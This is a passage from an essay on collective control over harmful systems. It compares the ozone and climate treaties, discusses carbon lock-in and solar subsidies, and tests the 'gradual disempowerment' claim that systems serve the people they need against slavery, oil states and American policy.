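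The toll nearly failed several times for political reasons. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, halted it in 2024 shortly before it was due to start. She later revived it at a lower price and became its best-known defender, as Trotter (2026) recounts in *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing*. Opponents filed nearly a dozen lawsuits, according to 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC*. The Trump administration tried to withdraw federal approval, but a judge ruled the attempt unlawful. In November 2026 the administration offered other large cities $100 million for traffic schemes that could include similar charges, according to Nessen (2026) in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*.

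### Why the changes stayed local

Central Manhattan and the Netherlands had both kept much of what people need to live without driving. Most people entering central Manhattan already came by public transport, and many Dutch people had never stopped cycling. A spread-out suburb doesn't have enough people near each bus stop to fill frequent buses. About 125 acres lie within a quarter of a mile of a stop, so 2,500 households could walk to it at 20 homes an acre, but only 250 could at two homes an acre. A toll there would mostly charge people for trips they couldn't make any other way. To give them alternatives, the suburb would have to let people build more homes and shops near one another, which takes decades and which existing homeowners often oppose.

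A city can now restrict cars on its own more easily than Cincinnati could in 1923. Visitors to Manhattan need no special equipment because cameras read their number plates. But other cities can ignore a scheme even if it succeeds. In Dafoe's theory, rivals have to copy a powerful weapon or risk defeat in war. Houston runs no such risk by keeping its roads as they are. Competition between cities is mild enough to let one city restrict cars, but this also means there is little pressure on others to follow.

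People made many of the decisions behind car-dependent cities deliberately. Families chose cars, officials chose the traffic codes, and Cincinnati's voters rejected a limit on cars' speed. But nobody voted on whether people too young or too old to drive should be able to reach a shop. Later generations inherited the layout of these cities, and most have been able to correct it only one street or district at a time.

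The people most exposed to the danger have often had the least say. According to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), more than half of those who die on the world's roads are pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, and 92 percent of deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, which have about 60 percent of the vehicles. Even New York's corrective toll is charged to commuters from New Jersey, who can't vote for the New York politicians who set it.

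## Fossil fuels and ozone-destroying chemicals

A country that burns less oil to slow global warming shares the benefit with everyone on Earth, whereas a city that restricts cars keeps most of the benefit, in quieter and safer streets. Other countries can also cancel the climate benefit by burning more. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) posed the same problem because they damaged the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, wherever people released them.

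Governments adopted a treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987 and one on climate in 1992. Production of the chemicals has almost stopped, but yearly emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2) from fossil fuels have grown by about 70 percent since 1992. Much the same governments dealt with both problems at about the same time, so general conditions at the time cannot explain the difference.

### Thirteen years from warning to treaty

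Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In the late 1920s the American chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) also worked as refrigerants and were neither flammable nor poisonous. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were dangerous high in the atmosphere because of the same stability that made them safe in a kitchen. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift upwards for years until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. It can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction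 removes it.

Before anyone had measured a loss of ozone, many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. Other uses of CFCs kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone above their Antarctic station was falling by about a third each spring, which no model had predicted. Diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs were the cause. By then CFCs were more than fifty years old and in nearly every refrigerator, but it was not too late to act, as Croy's reply to Collingridge would suggest.

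The original treaty required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. But members can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries. The new schedule then binds every member without another round of ratification. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996, while developing countries had until 2010.

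Members also agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out to make CFCs would lose more customers each time another country joined. China and India still stayed out at first, because they wanted affordable refrigerators and had not caused the damage. They joined after the members set up a fund in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs, and eventually every country joined.

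According to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-destroying substances. The ozone layer recovers much more slowly because CFCs stay in the air for fifty to a hundred years. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the UN's 2022 assessment that, under current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

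The ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American government's atmospheric agency, attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. One NASA scientist estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still held as much of the ozone-destroying chemicals as it did in 2000.

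### Illegal CFCs and harmful substitutes

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, even though countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, but never located the source of the rest. Chinese foam makers told undercover investigators from an environmental group that they used CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Chinese government inspected factories and punished offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

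Even when the ban was decades old and substitutes were on sale, the treaty's members still had to enforce it. They could do so because distant instruments can detect the gas in the air. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that scientists are losing this ability. In November 2026 the members failed to agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. They did agree on $695 million for the fund for the next three years, almost half of it left over from earlier years. An expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

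The treaty also exempted ozone-destroying substances that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals, because negotiators expected this use to decline and very little to leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study that found this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent of the substances escape, compared with the 0.5 percent originally assumed. At current rates, these leaks could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

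Many of the substitutes caused new problems. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, don't harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Ellul could have used this as an example of one technical remedy creating the need for another. The treaty's members did respond, extending it to HFCs in 2016. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the extension will avoid between 0.3 and 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

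### Emissions since 1992

The 1992 climate treaty committed governments to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate. It set no limits for individual countries, although industrial countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits, but only for industrial countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew once it was clearly going to miss its target. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target.

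Fossil CO2 emissions were about 22.5 billion tonnes in 1992. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, 0.4 percent less than in 2025. Oil emissions fell by 1.9 percent, probably because of the conflict in Iran, while coal emissions rose by 0.6 percent.

It is too early to call the projected 0.4 percent fall in fossil CO2 emissions in 2026 a turning point. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent. The estimate for 2025 has also risen, from 38.1 billion tonnes in Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025) to 38.4 billion, an increase about twice as large as the projected fall. Total emissions are still heading for a record because land-use changes such as deforestation are adding more, according to Katz-Rosene's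 *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026).

### What one power station commits people to

Gregory Unruh, a business scholar, argued in *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000) that machines and institutions that grew up together, which he called a "techno-institutional complex", had locked industrial economies into fossil fuels. For much of the twentieth century, for example, American regulators let electricity companies earn a set return on whatever they invested, so the companies gained by building power stations. Larger stations made electricity cheaper, and customers bought more appliances, which justified building more stations. In Unruh's account the government helps to maintain lock-in, whereas in Arthur's model it could break lock-in with a large enough subsidy.

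A fossil-fuel plant also lasts a long time, and people can estimate what it will emit if they go on using it as they do now. Researchers call these its committed emissions. Suppose a coal-fired power station has a capacity of 1,000 megawatts and runs 60 percent of the time. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so it produces 1,000 × 8,760 × 0.6 = 5.26 million megawatt-hours. At 0.9 tonnes of CO2 for each of these, it emits 4.7 million tonnes a year, or 189 million over a working life of forty years. If it is ten years old today, what remains depends on how its owners run it:

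| What the owners do | Years left | Remaining emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Run it as now until it is 40 | 30 | 142 million tonnes |
| Run it as now and close it at 30 | 20 | 95 million tonnes |
| Run it half as much until it is 40 | 30 | 71 million tonnes |

The word "committed" is slightly misleading because it describes a forecast, but owners have a good reason to make that forecast come true. Suppose electricity from this station costs $70 a megawatt-hour, with $35 going to construction and $35 to coal and staff. If solar power with batteries cost $50, it would be a better choice than building another such station. But closing the old one would not be worthwhile, because the construction money is already spent and running the station costs only $35.

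In *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (2019), Dan Tong and colleagues estimated that the world's power stations, factories, vehicles and buildings in use in 2018 would emit another 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over their remaining lifetimes, and that planned power stations would add 188 billion. The first figure ranged from 226 to 1,479 billion, depending on assumptions about lifetimes and use. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, gave almost the same central estimates, 660 billion tonnes for existing equipment and 850 billion with planned equipment included.

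The world has emitted roughly 300 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 since Tong and colleagues made their count. Even if all of it had come from the machines they included, those machines would still have about 360 billion tonnes left to emit, and people have built many more since. The Global Carbon Project estimates that only 150 billion tonnes can still enter the air before warming reaches 1.5 °C. On that central estimate, people could stay within the limit only by retiring much working equipment early. Removing the CO2 afterwards is not currently a substitute, because all methods other than planting trees and the like together remove less in a year than fossil fuels emit in half an hour.

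The ozone treaty hardly faced this difficulty. It ended CFC production but let people keep their refrigerators, which would wear out in about fifteen years anyway.

### Why the two treaties turned out so differently

One common explanation is that there were few CFC producers to persuade. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. But fossil fuel production is also concentrated in relatively few companies. In 2025, the Carbon Majors database traced more than half of the world's fossil CO2 emissions in 2023 to the products of 36 companies. Governments own many of these and could limit their output, but the companies' customers would then need another fuel.

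Substitutes for CFCs seem to have been easier to find than substitutes for fossil fuels. This wasn't obvious in 1987, when industry had no proven replacement for CFCs in refrigerators or car air conditioning. Once the treaty guaranteed a market, chemical companies developed replacements within a few years. Electronics firms found that they could clean many circuit boards with water or avoid cleaning them, and some saved money. Cheap substitutes were therefore partly a result of the treaty. Even so, CFCs had only a handful of uses, while fossil fuels supplied most of the energy for manufacturing and transport.

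In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett concentrated on what a country gains by acting alone. Suppose twenty identical countries share the damage from climate change equally, and each tonne of CO2 does $200 of damage worldwide and costs $50 to avoid. A country that avoids one tonne pays $50 and saves itself only $10 of damage, so it loses $40. If all twenty do so, each pays $50 and saves $200, a gain of $150. But a country that does nothing while the other nineteen act gains $190, so every government can sincerely want an agreement to cut emissions and still do best by leaving the work to others.

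The figures for CFCs were very different. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Barrett noted that the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion even if no other country had taken part, or about $65 for every dollar spent. The estimate covers more than a century and depends on how one values lives far in the future. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold, the United States would still have gained by acting alone.

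Barrett's analysis also explains the Montreal Protocol's trade rules. Countries with less at stake than the United States needed another reason to join, and the trade rules and the treaty's fund gave them one. The Kyoto Protocol had nothing comparable. Its penalty for missing a target was a stricter target in the next period, which a country could avoid by leaving the treaty.

I find this explanation the most convincing, but it depends on how much damage a tonne of CO2 does. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimate the damage at more than $1,000 and conclude that large countries such as the United States would gain by cutting emissions even if other countries did not. If they are right, national self-interest can't fully explain why the United States has done so little. Its government may not believe the estimate, or may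 care more about the people who would pay now than about those who would benefit in 2070.

Organised opposition is one reason governments might think this way. Companies that produced or used fossil fuels formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, and it spent more than a decade disputing the science and lobbying against limits. Exxon's own scientists had meanwhile been predicting global warming quite accurately. But CFC makers also formed a lobby and disputed the science. DuPont dropped its resistance in stages between 1986 and 1988. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it expected to sell the replacements. An oil company that did the same would have given up nearly its whole business. Opposition also can't explain the growth of emissions in China, where no such lobby needed to persuade voters.

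HFCs help separate some of these explanations. They harm people by warming the planet, as CO2 does, and their victims are just as distant. If people were unwilling to make sacrifices for the climate, an agreement on HFCs should have failed too. Instead, governments added HFCs to a treaty that already had trade rules and a fund, and production is now falling. HFCs also had few producers and affordable replacements. This suggests that the cost of alternatives and the design of the agreement matter more than whether the harm is to ozone or to the climate. Because HFCs had both advantages, their case doesn't show which of the two matters more.

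### Lost control, or a choice by those who gain?

Governments have often chosen to keep fossil fuels cheap. The International Monetary Fund estimated that they spent $1.3 trillion on this in 2022, when the war in Ukraine had raised prices. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. France cancelled a rise in fuel tax in 2018 after weeks of protest. These were deliberate refusals, like Cincinnati's vote against speed governors.

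Many people also have good reasons to burn more fossil fuel, such as running a family's first refrigerator on coal power. The Global Carbon Project expects India's emissions to rise by 4.4 percent in 2026, but the average Indian still causes only about a sixth as much fossil CO2 as the average American.

Other countries reduced their dependence on fossil fuels, which weakens the argument that nobody could. France replaced most of its oil- and coal-fired electricity with nuclear power in about fifteen years after the oil crisis of 1973. Britain got about 40 percent of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Both had alternatives available, and France's motive was to import less oil, but both had less difficulty than Unruh's theory would suggest.

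The people of Tuvalu, a country of low coral islands in the Pacific, did not choose continued emissions. They know the harm, and since 1990 they and other island states have campaigned for cuts in every forum open to them. No single country could meet their demands by cutting its own emissions. China produces 32 percent of fossil carbon dioxide emissions, but if it stopped, the rest of the world would still emit about 26 billion tonnes a year, more than the whole world did in 1992. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, Tuvalu's problem is therefore structural, unlike that of the British workers of 1812, whom Parliament alone could have helped.

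Most people's interests in climate policy fall somewhere between those of Tuvalu's residents and those of a coal mine owner. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre et al., 2024) reports a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. In it, 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming, but respondents thought only 43 percent of their compatriots would. The survey did not require anyone to pay, and voters in Washington State were less generous when real money was involved. Still, if even part of this willingness is genuine, emissions are higher than many people would choose if they could rely on others to do their share. Although a politician who appealed to the other 31 percent might well win an election, this failure to coordinate is a real loss of collective control.

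### How solar panels became cheap

Solar panels cost more than a hundred times as much in the mid-1970s as they do now. Gregory Nemet, who studies energy policy, traces the decline in *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) to support from a series of governments. The United States paid for early research and bought panels for satellites. Japan subsidised rooftop systems in the 1990s. A German law of 2000 guaranteed panel owners a high price for their electricity for twenty years, which created a mass market. Chinese manufacturers, with help from local governments, built the factories to supply it.

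Each time the world's total production of solar panels doubled, their price fell by roughly 20 percent. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to about 11 percent of its original level. But ten doublings mean making about a thousand times as many panels, and few people would buy them without a subsidy until they became cheap. The same process is behind Arthur's lock-in, except that here governments paid to build up the technology that was behind. Batteries have followed a similar course. According to the research company BloombergNEF, the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack was $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, compared with more than $1,000 in 2010.

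Subsidies don't always lower prices. Governments supported nuclear power at least as generously, yet American reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them. The governments that supported solar power had different motives, such as energy security in Japan and exports in China, and nobody coordinated them. But lowering the price was a stated purpose of the German law, and the price fell. That makes solar power a fairly good example of people deliberately steering a technology.

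Cheap solar panels also get around the problem that Barrett described. Germany's subsidies would have been a poor bargain if they had only reduced Germany's own emissions. But they helped make panels affordable for people in Pakistan, who have bought them in enormous numbers since 2023. Grid electricity there is expensive and unreliable, so people have a reason to buy panels even without a treaty or concern for the climate.

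So far, clean energy has slowed the growth of emissions more than it has reduced them. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand, and that half of the emissions they avoid are in China. Fossil fuels still supply most of the demand that already existed. Emissions will fall steadily only if clean energy grows faster than demand and then becomes cheap enough to displace power stations that people have already paid for.

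### Who decided, and who can still change it

Nobody intended to damage the ozone layer or warm the planet. Governments decided to stop the damage to the ozone layer. They have known since 1992 that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, so emissions since then are at least partly the result of decisions.

People lost very little by giving up CFCs. Fossil fuels have brought far greater benefits, including heating, fertiliser and quick travel for billions of people. Much of their harm falls on others, particularly people in hot, poor countries and people not yet born.

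If emissions of CFCs stay low, the ozone layer will largely recover within the lifetime of today's children. The climate would not recover that quickly even if people stopped emitting CO2 altogether. Temperatures would probably stop rising within a few years but would stay near their new level for centuries. People can still control how much more the planet warms, but they have little ability to cool it again.

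Neither treaty gives the unborn a say, but the two differ in how their members make decisions. The ozone treaty allows a vote, though its members have nearly always agreed without one. Members of the climate treaty have never agreed on voting rules, so since the 1990s they have had to decide almost everything by consensus. Consensus gives Tuvalu as much say as any other country, and it also lets a few oil exporters block what nearly every other country wants.

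## Plantations, oil states and corporations: whether systems that need people serve them

The argument for gradual disempowerment depends most on the historical claim that governments treat people well because they need them. The oil exporters that can block a climate agreement are a useful test of this claim. They get most of their income from a product that few of their citizens help to produce, and some of their governments collect hardly any tax from individuals. If the claim is right, these governments should have less reason than most to treat their people well.

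David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who helped write that argument, said in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks democracy spread through competition between countries rather than moral progress, because countries that educated their people and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. Kulveit and colleagues add that even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, who can refuse orders.

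### War, taxes and concessions

The American sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared European rulers with racketeers, who charge people for protection from dangers they create themselves. Kings fought to hold off or defeat their rivals. War was expensive, so they borrowed and taxed, and they needed officials, courts and accounts to tax people. Tilly thinks national states arose this way, though none of the kings planned to create one. Britain, for example, raised its taxes from 15 percent of national income to 24 percent while it was fighting Napoleon.

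When ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded guaranteed rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, which limited what later rulers could do. Resistance worked best with powerful allies. Tilly thinks the revolt against Charles I in the 1640s changed English politics far more than the previous century's rebellions had, partly because many of the gentry turned against the king.

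Tilly therefore gives less weight to need itself than Duvenaud does in his remark. He borrows an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane, in which a prince can hold off his enemies and keep his subjects in line for 50 million pounds. The prince collects 75 million in taxes and keeps the remaining 25 million. How much he keeps depends on how much his taxpayers can refuse to pay. If he could collect only 60 million, he would keep 10 million, though he would need his taxpayers just as much.

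Many twentieth-century governments got their weapons and military training from abroad, often from the United States or the Soviet Union. Their armies did not have to bargain with the population for support, and Tilly thought this helped explain why soldiers had so much power in these countries. This fits the claim that rulers who don't need their people have less reason to listen to them. But he warned that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", and former colonies differed from Europe in many other ways.

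Rulers who need people can also give them benefits that mainly serve the rulers. Kulveit and colleagues give public schooling as an example of what states provide because they depend on their citizens. In a work they cite, the political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach the poor to obey.

### Cotton and the people who grew it

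The American South before the Civil War is much harder to reconcile with Duvenaud's remark. The only cotton that grew well inland had seeds that clung to the fibre, and a worker could clean only about a pound a day by hand. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, patented in 1794, pulled the fibre through slots too narrow for the seeds, so one worker could clean perhaps fifty pounds. Planting, weeding and picking still took as many workers as before. American output grew from a few thousand bales in 1790 to about four million in 1860, when cotton made up more than half of the country's exports.

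Enslaved people did most of this work. Their number rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860, mainly through births, because Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808. The gin contributed to this growth, as did demand from British mills and the government's seizure of Native American land for cotton.

Planters depended heavily on the people they enslaved. By 1860 a young man sold in New Orleans for perhaps $1,800, more than three times the price in 1800. At such prices, the South's enslaved people were worth more than all the country's railways and factories combined. This gave owners a reason to keep them alive, but mostly once they were old enough to work. The economic historian Richard Steckel studied the heights that ships' captains recorded when carrying slaves along the coast. Adults were taller than most Europeans of the time, but young children were among the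 smallest ever measured, and Steckel estimated that nearly half died before five. The survivors caught up in their teens, after they had started working in the fields and, he thought, getting better food.

Owners' need for enslaved people's labor also gave them reasons to harm those people. Owners and traders moved about a million enslaved people from older states such as Virginia to the new cotton lands, and separated many of them from their families. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found that the amount of cotton an average worker picked in a day roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862. They mainly credit new varieties that were easier to pick. The historian Edward Baptist instead attributed the increase to overseers whipping people who missed their quotas. Olmstead and Rhode have better evidence about what caused the increase, but nobody disputes that whipping was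 common.

In 1970, the economist Evsey Domar suggested why being needed can make people's lives worse. Where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, a free worker can demand nearly everything he produces, so an employer gains a lot by preventing him from leaving. A field hand might produce $100 worth of cotton a year and cost $20 to feed and house. If planters had to compete for him, his wage might rise to $90, leaving his employer $10. A planter who could hold him by force would keep $80, so force would be more profitable than hiring as long as it cost less than $70 a year. If the price of cotton doubled and the free wage rose to $190, force would be more profitable at any cost below $170.

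Southern governments kept the cost of holding people in slavery low for the planters. Patrols stopped black people on the roads, and several states made it a crime to teach slaves to read. In 1806 Virginia required newly freed people to leave the state within a year. In 1832 its legislature debated ending slavery and decided against it. From 1850 a federal law obliged Northerners to help return runaways. The census that year counted only about 1,000 successful escapes among 3.2 million enslaved people.

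Domar recognised that scarce labour did not always lead to coercion. The Black Death killed perhaps half of England's population in 1348 and 1349. Parliament tried to hold wages down by law, but workers found landlords willing to pay more, and serfdom had nearly disappeared by 1500. Landlords in Poland and Prussia were also short of workers, but over the next few centuries they tied peasants more firmly to the land. Historians still argue about the reasons. Robert Brenner thought that villagers in western Europe were better organised against their lords. If so, the outcome depended on the peasants' power rather than on how much landlords needed them.

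Enslaved Americans found ways to use the planters' dependence on them. They worked slowly, broke tools and hid in the woods, and owners sometimes made concessions on hours or garden plots. But anyone who refused to work outright faced whipping or sale and had almost nowhere to go. The arrival of the Union army gave them somewhere to go. About half a million people fled to its lines during the Civil War, and about 180,000 black men served in the army. W. E. B. Du Bois later called this movement a general strike. The planters had needed enslaved workers just as much in 1855, but there had been no army nearby to take them in.

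### Governments that live on oil

Unlike plantation owners, who depended on their workers, the rulers of oil states can become rich without most people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether this makes oil states less democratic. He scored 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic). He then checked whether large oil exporters scored lower than he would expect from four facts about them five years earlier: their score, income, Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries).

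Ross estimated that oil exports worth about 45 percent of the economy, as in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, lowered a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points. The effect seemed larger in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, an oil discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the predicted score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

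Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. Farming employs many more people than oil and brings the government less income, so this finding also fits the claim that systems serve the people they need, although the cotton South would have been a glaring exception.

Kulveit and colleagues emphasise taxation, because a government that does not tax its citizens has less reason to represent them. Ross found some support for this: the apparent effect of oil shrank by 17 percent when he accounted for how much revenue came from personal and business taxes. It shrank by 7 percent when he accounted for government spending and 6 percent for military spending, so taxation seems to explain only a modest part of the effect. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when Ross allowed two or three years, instead of one, for taxes to have an effect.

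Much of Ross's evidence comes from comparing countries with one another, and Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil. A fixed-effects model compares each country only with itself at other times, which removes the influence of anything about the country that never changes, such as its geography or colonial past. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used such a model.

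In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. They suspected that earlier studies had partly confused cause and effect, since a dictator who can't attract other industries may rely more on oil. They also looked separately at 53 countries that depended on oil or minerals and concluded that at most eight might have suffered politically.

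*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and argued that the long period it covered had hidden a recent change. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies more than twice as often as countries with much oil. Andersen and Ross found this change even with fixed effects.

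They also objected that Haber and Menaldo's examination of the 53 countries lacked a comparison group. If an oil country's score rises from 2 to 4 while similar countries without oil go from 2 to 7, oil may have held the country back by three points even though it became more democratic.

The timing is good evidence for the claim about need, because the same oil seems to have had little effect until governments could live on the money. Countries that start to run out of oil also support it. Of 36 countries whose production fell for at least ten years, 33 were more democratic ten years after the peak, and their average gain in democracy was larger than the worldwide trend would predict.

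Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. The political scientist Ranjit Lall handled missing data differently and got results that supported Andersen and Ross. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found apparent evidence of an effect when they ignored the institutions each country already had, which suggests that earlier history explains part of the apparent effect. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson say there is still no consensus that the effect exists, but see substantial evidence that great oil wealth helps authoritarian governments survive. Countries that were already democratic may be fairly safe. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll conclude that Guyana's enormous oil discovery has not fundamentally changed its politics, although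 the country has been producing oil only since 2019.

Less democracy does not always mean worse living conditions. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens pay no income tax, and many have well-paid government jobs. Only about one resident in ten is a citizen, though. Migrants do most of the work, and for decades the law required them to get their employer's permission to change jobs. Qatar ended that requirement in 2020, after years of foreign criticism as it prepared to host the football World Cup. If being needed protected people, the migrants should have been better off than the citizens.

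### Have states and companies already escaped?

Some writers think people lost control to artificial agents centuries ago. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as an artificial man, which people make for their own protection and must then obey. In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman argues that modern states and companies are artificial agents of this kind. They can own property, make binding promises and outlive everyone who works for them. The science fiction writer Charlie Stross called companies "slow AI" in a 2017 talk because they pursue revenue whether or not the people inside them care about it.

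Britain's debt from abolishing slavery illustrates Runciman's point. When Britain ended slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, Parliament paid the slaveholders £20 million in compensation and the enslaved people nothing. The government borrowed most of the money and did not redeem the last of the bonds carrying the debt until 2015. Taxpayers descended from enslaved people therefore helped pay for a promise that nobody alive had made, though their government could have broken it. Tilly describes how the French crown stopped paying some of its Paris bondholders, which helped turn them against it in a civil war.

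Kulveit and colleagues respond to the idea that states and companies escaped human control long ago by saying that all the parts of these institutions are human. Employees can strike or leak documents, and soldiers can refuse to shoot. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and local officials and commanders held back the forces assembled to stop them. The government fell within weeks. In Beijing a few months earlier, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against protesters. The army replaced him, his troops entered the city under other officers, and he went to prison.

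Refusal protects people only if a ruler can't easily find somebody else to carry out the order. Suppose he can ask ten commanders in turn, and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. All ten will refuse only about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10), so he has about an 89 percent chance of finding one who agrees. If he needs at least five of the ten to act together, his chance falls to about 3 percent. A tax system or a mass army is closer to the second case, because it needs many people to cooperate.

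Leaks can also take a long time. American tobacco companies had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking caused cancer, but disputed it in public for decades. In 1994 newspapers published internal documents that Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had copied from a law firm working for one of the companies. The documents helped states sue, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The companies could evidently be controlled, but the people who worked for them had kept them on a harmful course for forty years.

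Stross is right that replacing one executive may change little, since a successor faces the same investors. Legislatures can still change what all companies are allowed to do, as Britain's did with the Factory Acts. How well such laws protect people depends on whose wishes the legislature follows.

### Whose preferences American policy follows

For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to national policy, then checked whether the government made each change within four years. They compared the views of middle-income Americans, those near the top tenth by income, and organised interest groups.

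The government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time when one in five well-off Americans supported it, and about 45 percent of the time when four in five did. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the well-off and of interest groups, the views of middle-income Americans seemed to make almost no difference.

Later researchers found that this exaggerates how often ordinary people lose. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out in 2017 that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. Omar Bashir used simulated data to show that Gilens and Page's method could underestimate the influence of average citizens even when it was considerable.

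Gilens and Page replied that people who get what they want because the rich want it too have no power of their own. That is a fair point about influence, but the critics have the better case about outcomes. Either way, the American economy depended on middle-income workers throughout those years, and this dependence gave them no clear advantage over a much smaller, richer group.

### Being able to withhold something

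Duvenaud's remark is too strong as a general claim. Slavery shows that life can get very bad for people whom an economy needs, and being needed can make it worse by giving others a reason to hold them captive. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that people can bargain when they can act together to withhold something others depend on, and can do so without ruining themselves.

Even an oil state may depend on a small group in this way. In late 1978, striking workers cut Iran's oil production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, which helped bring down the Shah. The strikers could stop his government's income but could not decide what would replace him. The new rulers soon suppressed the independent workers' councils that had grown out of the strikes.

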